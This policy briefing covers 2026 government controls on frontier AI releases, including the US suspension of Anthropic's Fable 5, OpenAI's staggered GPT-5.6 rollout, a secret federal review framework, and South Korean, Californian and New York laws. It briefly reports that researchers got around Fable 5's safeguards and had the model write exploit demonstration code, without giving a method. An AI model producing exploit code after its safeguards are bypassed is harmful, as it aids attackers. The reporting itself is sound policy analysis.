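Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

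The department had sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic complied, although export-control experts doubted that the department had the authority, because people use these models remotely and export rules do not cover remote access.

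The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

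Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

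Anthropic also promised the government:

- earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- prompt warnings about serious ways around those safeguards
- staff and computing power for joint research
- help in developing a common, voluntary standard for the industry.

The executive order required none of this. Some of it extended cooperation that had begun nearly two years earlier, so the list overstates what the government gained from the dispute.

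### The government's case

Administration officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Several sources said the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new order. Officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock Mythos 5's full cyber abilities through Fable 5. The government saw a risk that foreign military intelligence could obtain the models, according to the headline of Freifeld's Reuters report.

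IAPP reports that a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". According to Lawfare, Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic offered to work on the flaw but would not withdraw the model in the meantime.

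Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the decision in Congress in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that such letters do not need approval from other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handled its assessment work. Yet Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

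If Anthropic described CAISI's view correctly, the technical case for withdrawing the model looks weak. But strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, and Anthropic had an interest in playing this one down. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly asked the government to lift the restrictions.

The government's case for having some emergency power is stronger. Attackers can exploit a newly discovered flaw within hours, while a new regulation takes months. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is highly critical of the administration but accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

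### OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI introduced three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, but offered them only to a small group of customers. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited access at the government's request and had told the government who the customers were. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI told reporters it sent customers' names to the government and received feedback. Their article describes the customers as approved by the government. TechSpot reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that the administration wanted time for intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments or criminals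 could use the models. The administration had not made clear which customers would qualify.

All three models were subject to the limit, although OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. OpenAI reported strong improvements in cyber abilities across all three, but said that Sol, the most capable, had not reached the most serious cyber risk level in its own safety framework. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the limited release, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress quotes.

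OpenAI had several reasons to agree. It had already promised to cooperate with the executive order, it said a short delay was the best route to a wide release, and it had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure. His remark makes it hard to call cooperation simply voluntary, even if OpenAI would have cooperated anyway.

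### A framework that only companies have seen

Officials said they had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. They would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August they discussed it with more than a dozen companies at the White House. Only those companies learned the details, and some participants were unsure whether the text was final, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

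Presidential advisers said at the meeting that they would not yet ask to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. The threshold for covering closed models remained secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked in October which models the framework covered, who could see it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in Europe because the AI Office can now demand access to models, so a developer could face both an EU duty to provide access and an unpublished American restriction on doing so.

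Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

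The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government still refused to release key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was a seven-page document dated 31 July called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

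The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged discussions within government. Classifying the test is easy to justify, since developers could train their models to pass it if they knew the questions, but it is harder to see why the procedure must be secret too. Tech Policy Press suggested keeping the test secret but publishing a threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

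Officials had also told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its model assessments while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tillipman. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May. Outsiders therefore lost a source of information about the government's testing just as that testing became more important.

### What American developers wanted instead

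After the events of June, some people in the industry wanted to return to regulation like President Biden's, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). 高 reports that companies disagreed about what a new law should contain. Anthropic wanted mandatory testing and opposed any federal law that would replace state safety laws with something weaker. OpenAI wanted one national standard. It hoped that California, New York and Illinois would first pass similar laws, which Congress could then adopt for the whole country. Google proposed an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by government, to check voluntary audits.

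Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed early restrictions on open-weight models. They benefited from the decision to leave such models out, though they may not have caused it. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned that the review could favour established companies. A start-up that was not at the White House in August would have to prepare for terms that its larger competitors had already read.

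Six companies also signed the September accord with Trump. Duball described the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The government was therefore promoting self-regulation in public while keeping its terms for reviewing models secret.

### South Korea suspends its fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, thirteen months after parliament passed it. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with AI and label AI-generated content. They have further duties for "high-impact" systems, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, and for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Most of the detail is in an enforcement decree and official guidelines. The Ministry of Science and ICT opened the draft decree for comment in November 2025, and the government approved the final text only days before the law took effect.

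Companies asked for a clearer definition of high-impact AI, flexible labelling rules and more time. A bill in parliament would have postponed the main duties for three years. The government kept the starting date but promised not to impose fines for at least a year. For some content, it also accepted labels that only software can read, though realistic deepfakes need labels that people can recognise.

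The definitions may have helped large developers more than the suspended fines did. The strictest safety duties apply only to models that reach 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and also meet other conditions. The ministry said around the time the law took effect that no existing model met all the conditions. Its main example of a high-impact system already in use was the highly automated vehicle. South Korea's human rights commission criticised the decree for defining high-impact AI too vaguely to protect the people most at risk.

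The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. It applies to failing to notify users, failing to appoint a required local representative, or ignoring an official order to correct a breach. That amount is trivial for OpenAI or Google, so suspending the fine cannot have changed their incentives much. It might matter to a start-up, but a start-up would probably worry more about the cost of legal advice.

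Startup Alliance surveyed 101 South Korean AI start-ups in December 2025 and found that only 2% had a formal plan for complying. The group supports start-ups, so it had a reason to publicise their difficulties. Many of the companies may also have needed to do little more than add a notice or label. Like the British survey before the GDPR, this one measured preparation, not compliance after the law took effect.

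Researchers could measure compliance with some duties fairly easily. They could open a sample of chatbots and image generators every month and record which ones notify users and label their output, as others did with cookie notices. Comparing the results from before and after fines become possible would show how much the threat of a fine matters. Checking how companies decide that a system is not high-impact would be much harder, because they make that judgement themselves.

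### California makes developers write their own rules

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. These companies must follow their frameworks, report on each new model and publish the reasons for any significant change within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

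Developers supply most of the detail themselves, so the law can apply before any agency has written rules. This largely avoids the problem California had with its privacy law, whose regulations arrived years late. The disadvantage is that two companies can have the same legal duty and very different safety standards.

The leading developers had published frameworks by January 2026. Most could build on similar documents they had written after their promises in Seoul. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company with two documents can make ambitious promises in the voluntary one while limiting what the state can enforce in the other. SB 53 restricts this tactic by also prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

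The Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated this coding model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developers' intentions, and that the company had not put these in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and said it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

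The campaigners could make a specific accusation because both the framework and OpenAI's report on the model were public. But OpenAI had written the disputed sentence itself, so it could argue about what it had meant. A company that expects such disputes has a reason to phrase its next framework more loosely.

The maximum fine is also small compared with the cost of delaying a release. A model that earns $100 million a month earns the $1 million maximum in about seven hours. If a promised safety test would delay the model's release by a week, skipping the test and paying a single maximum fine would cost much less than keeping the promise. This approach therefore works only if companies care about their reputation, their customers or possible stricter laws.

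### New York leaves more to a new office

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers amended it in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law instead requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

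New York's Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue further regulations, including on what developers must report. California's technology department can only recommend changes to the main definitions in California's law. A developer preparing for New York's law in late 2026 can reuse most of its Californian framework, but won't yet know what rules the new office will add.

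That office gives companies another chance to lobby. It also has an incentive to stay close to California's approach, because companies will object to preparing two different sets of documents. The Trump administration has also pressured states not to enforce their own AI laws, partly by threatening to withhold federal funds. Companies that expect this pressure to succeed may put off work that only New York requires.

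### Predictability, visibility and leverage

| | US federal framework | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company knows in advance | Little, unless officials have shown it the framework | The duties, but not when fines will begin | The duties, and its own promises |
| What outsiders can check | Only what companies or officials disclose | Notices and labels | Frameworks and reports on new models |
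| When companies have most leverage | Before officials settle the terms | While the decree and the length of the grace period are undecided | While they write their own frameworks |

Companies had considerable leverage over the American executive order before Trump signed it, when they reportedly helped to cut 60 days from the access period. They had much less once a model was ready to sell. If a finished model would earn $100 million a month and officials could delay it for two months, its developer would be better off accepting any demand that cost less than $200 million, while the officials would lose little by waiting. A public limit on the length of reviews would reduce this pressure, but the order limits only the length of the government's own access.

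South Korea's government has less power over individual products, because a company can sell its system during a dispute with the government. The government has also promised "at least" a year without fines, which gives companies a reason to ask for a longer period. The AI Act sets a fixed end date for the EU's similar period, so providers of general-purpose models could extend it only by persuading lawmakers to amend the Act.

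California's approach is the most predictable for developers, who know what they have promised and can change it. It also gives outsiders the most to examine. But each company chooses its own commitments, so one that promises little is less likely to violate the law than one that promises a lot.
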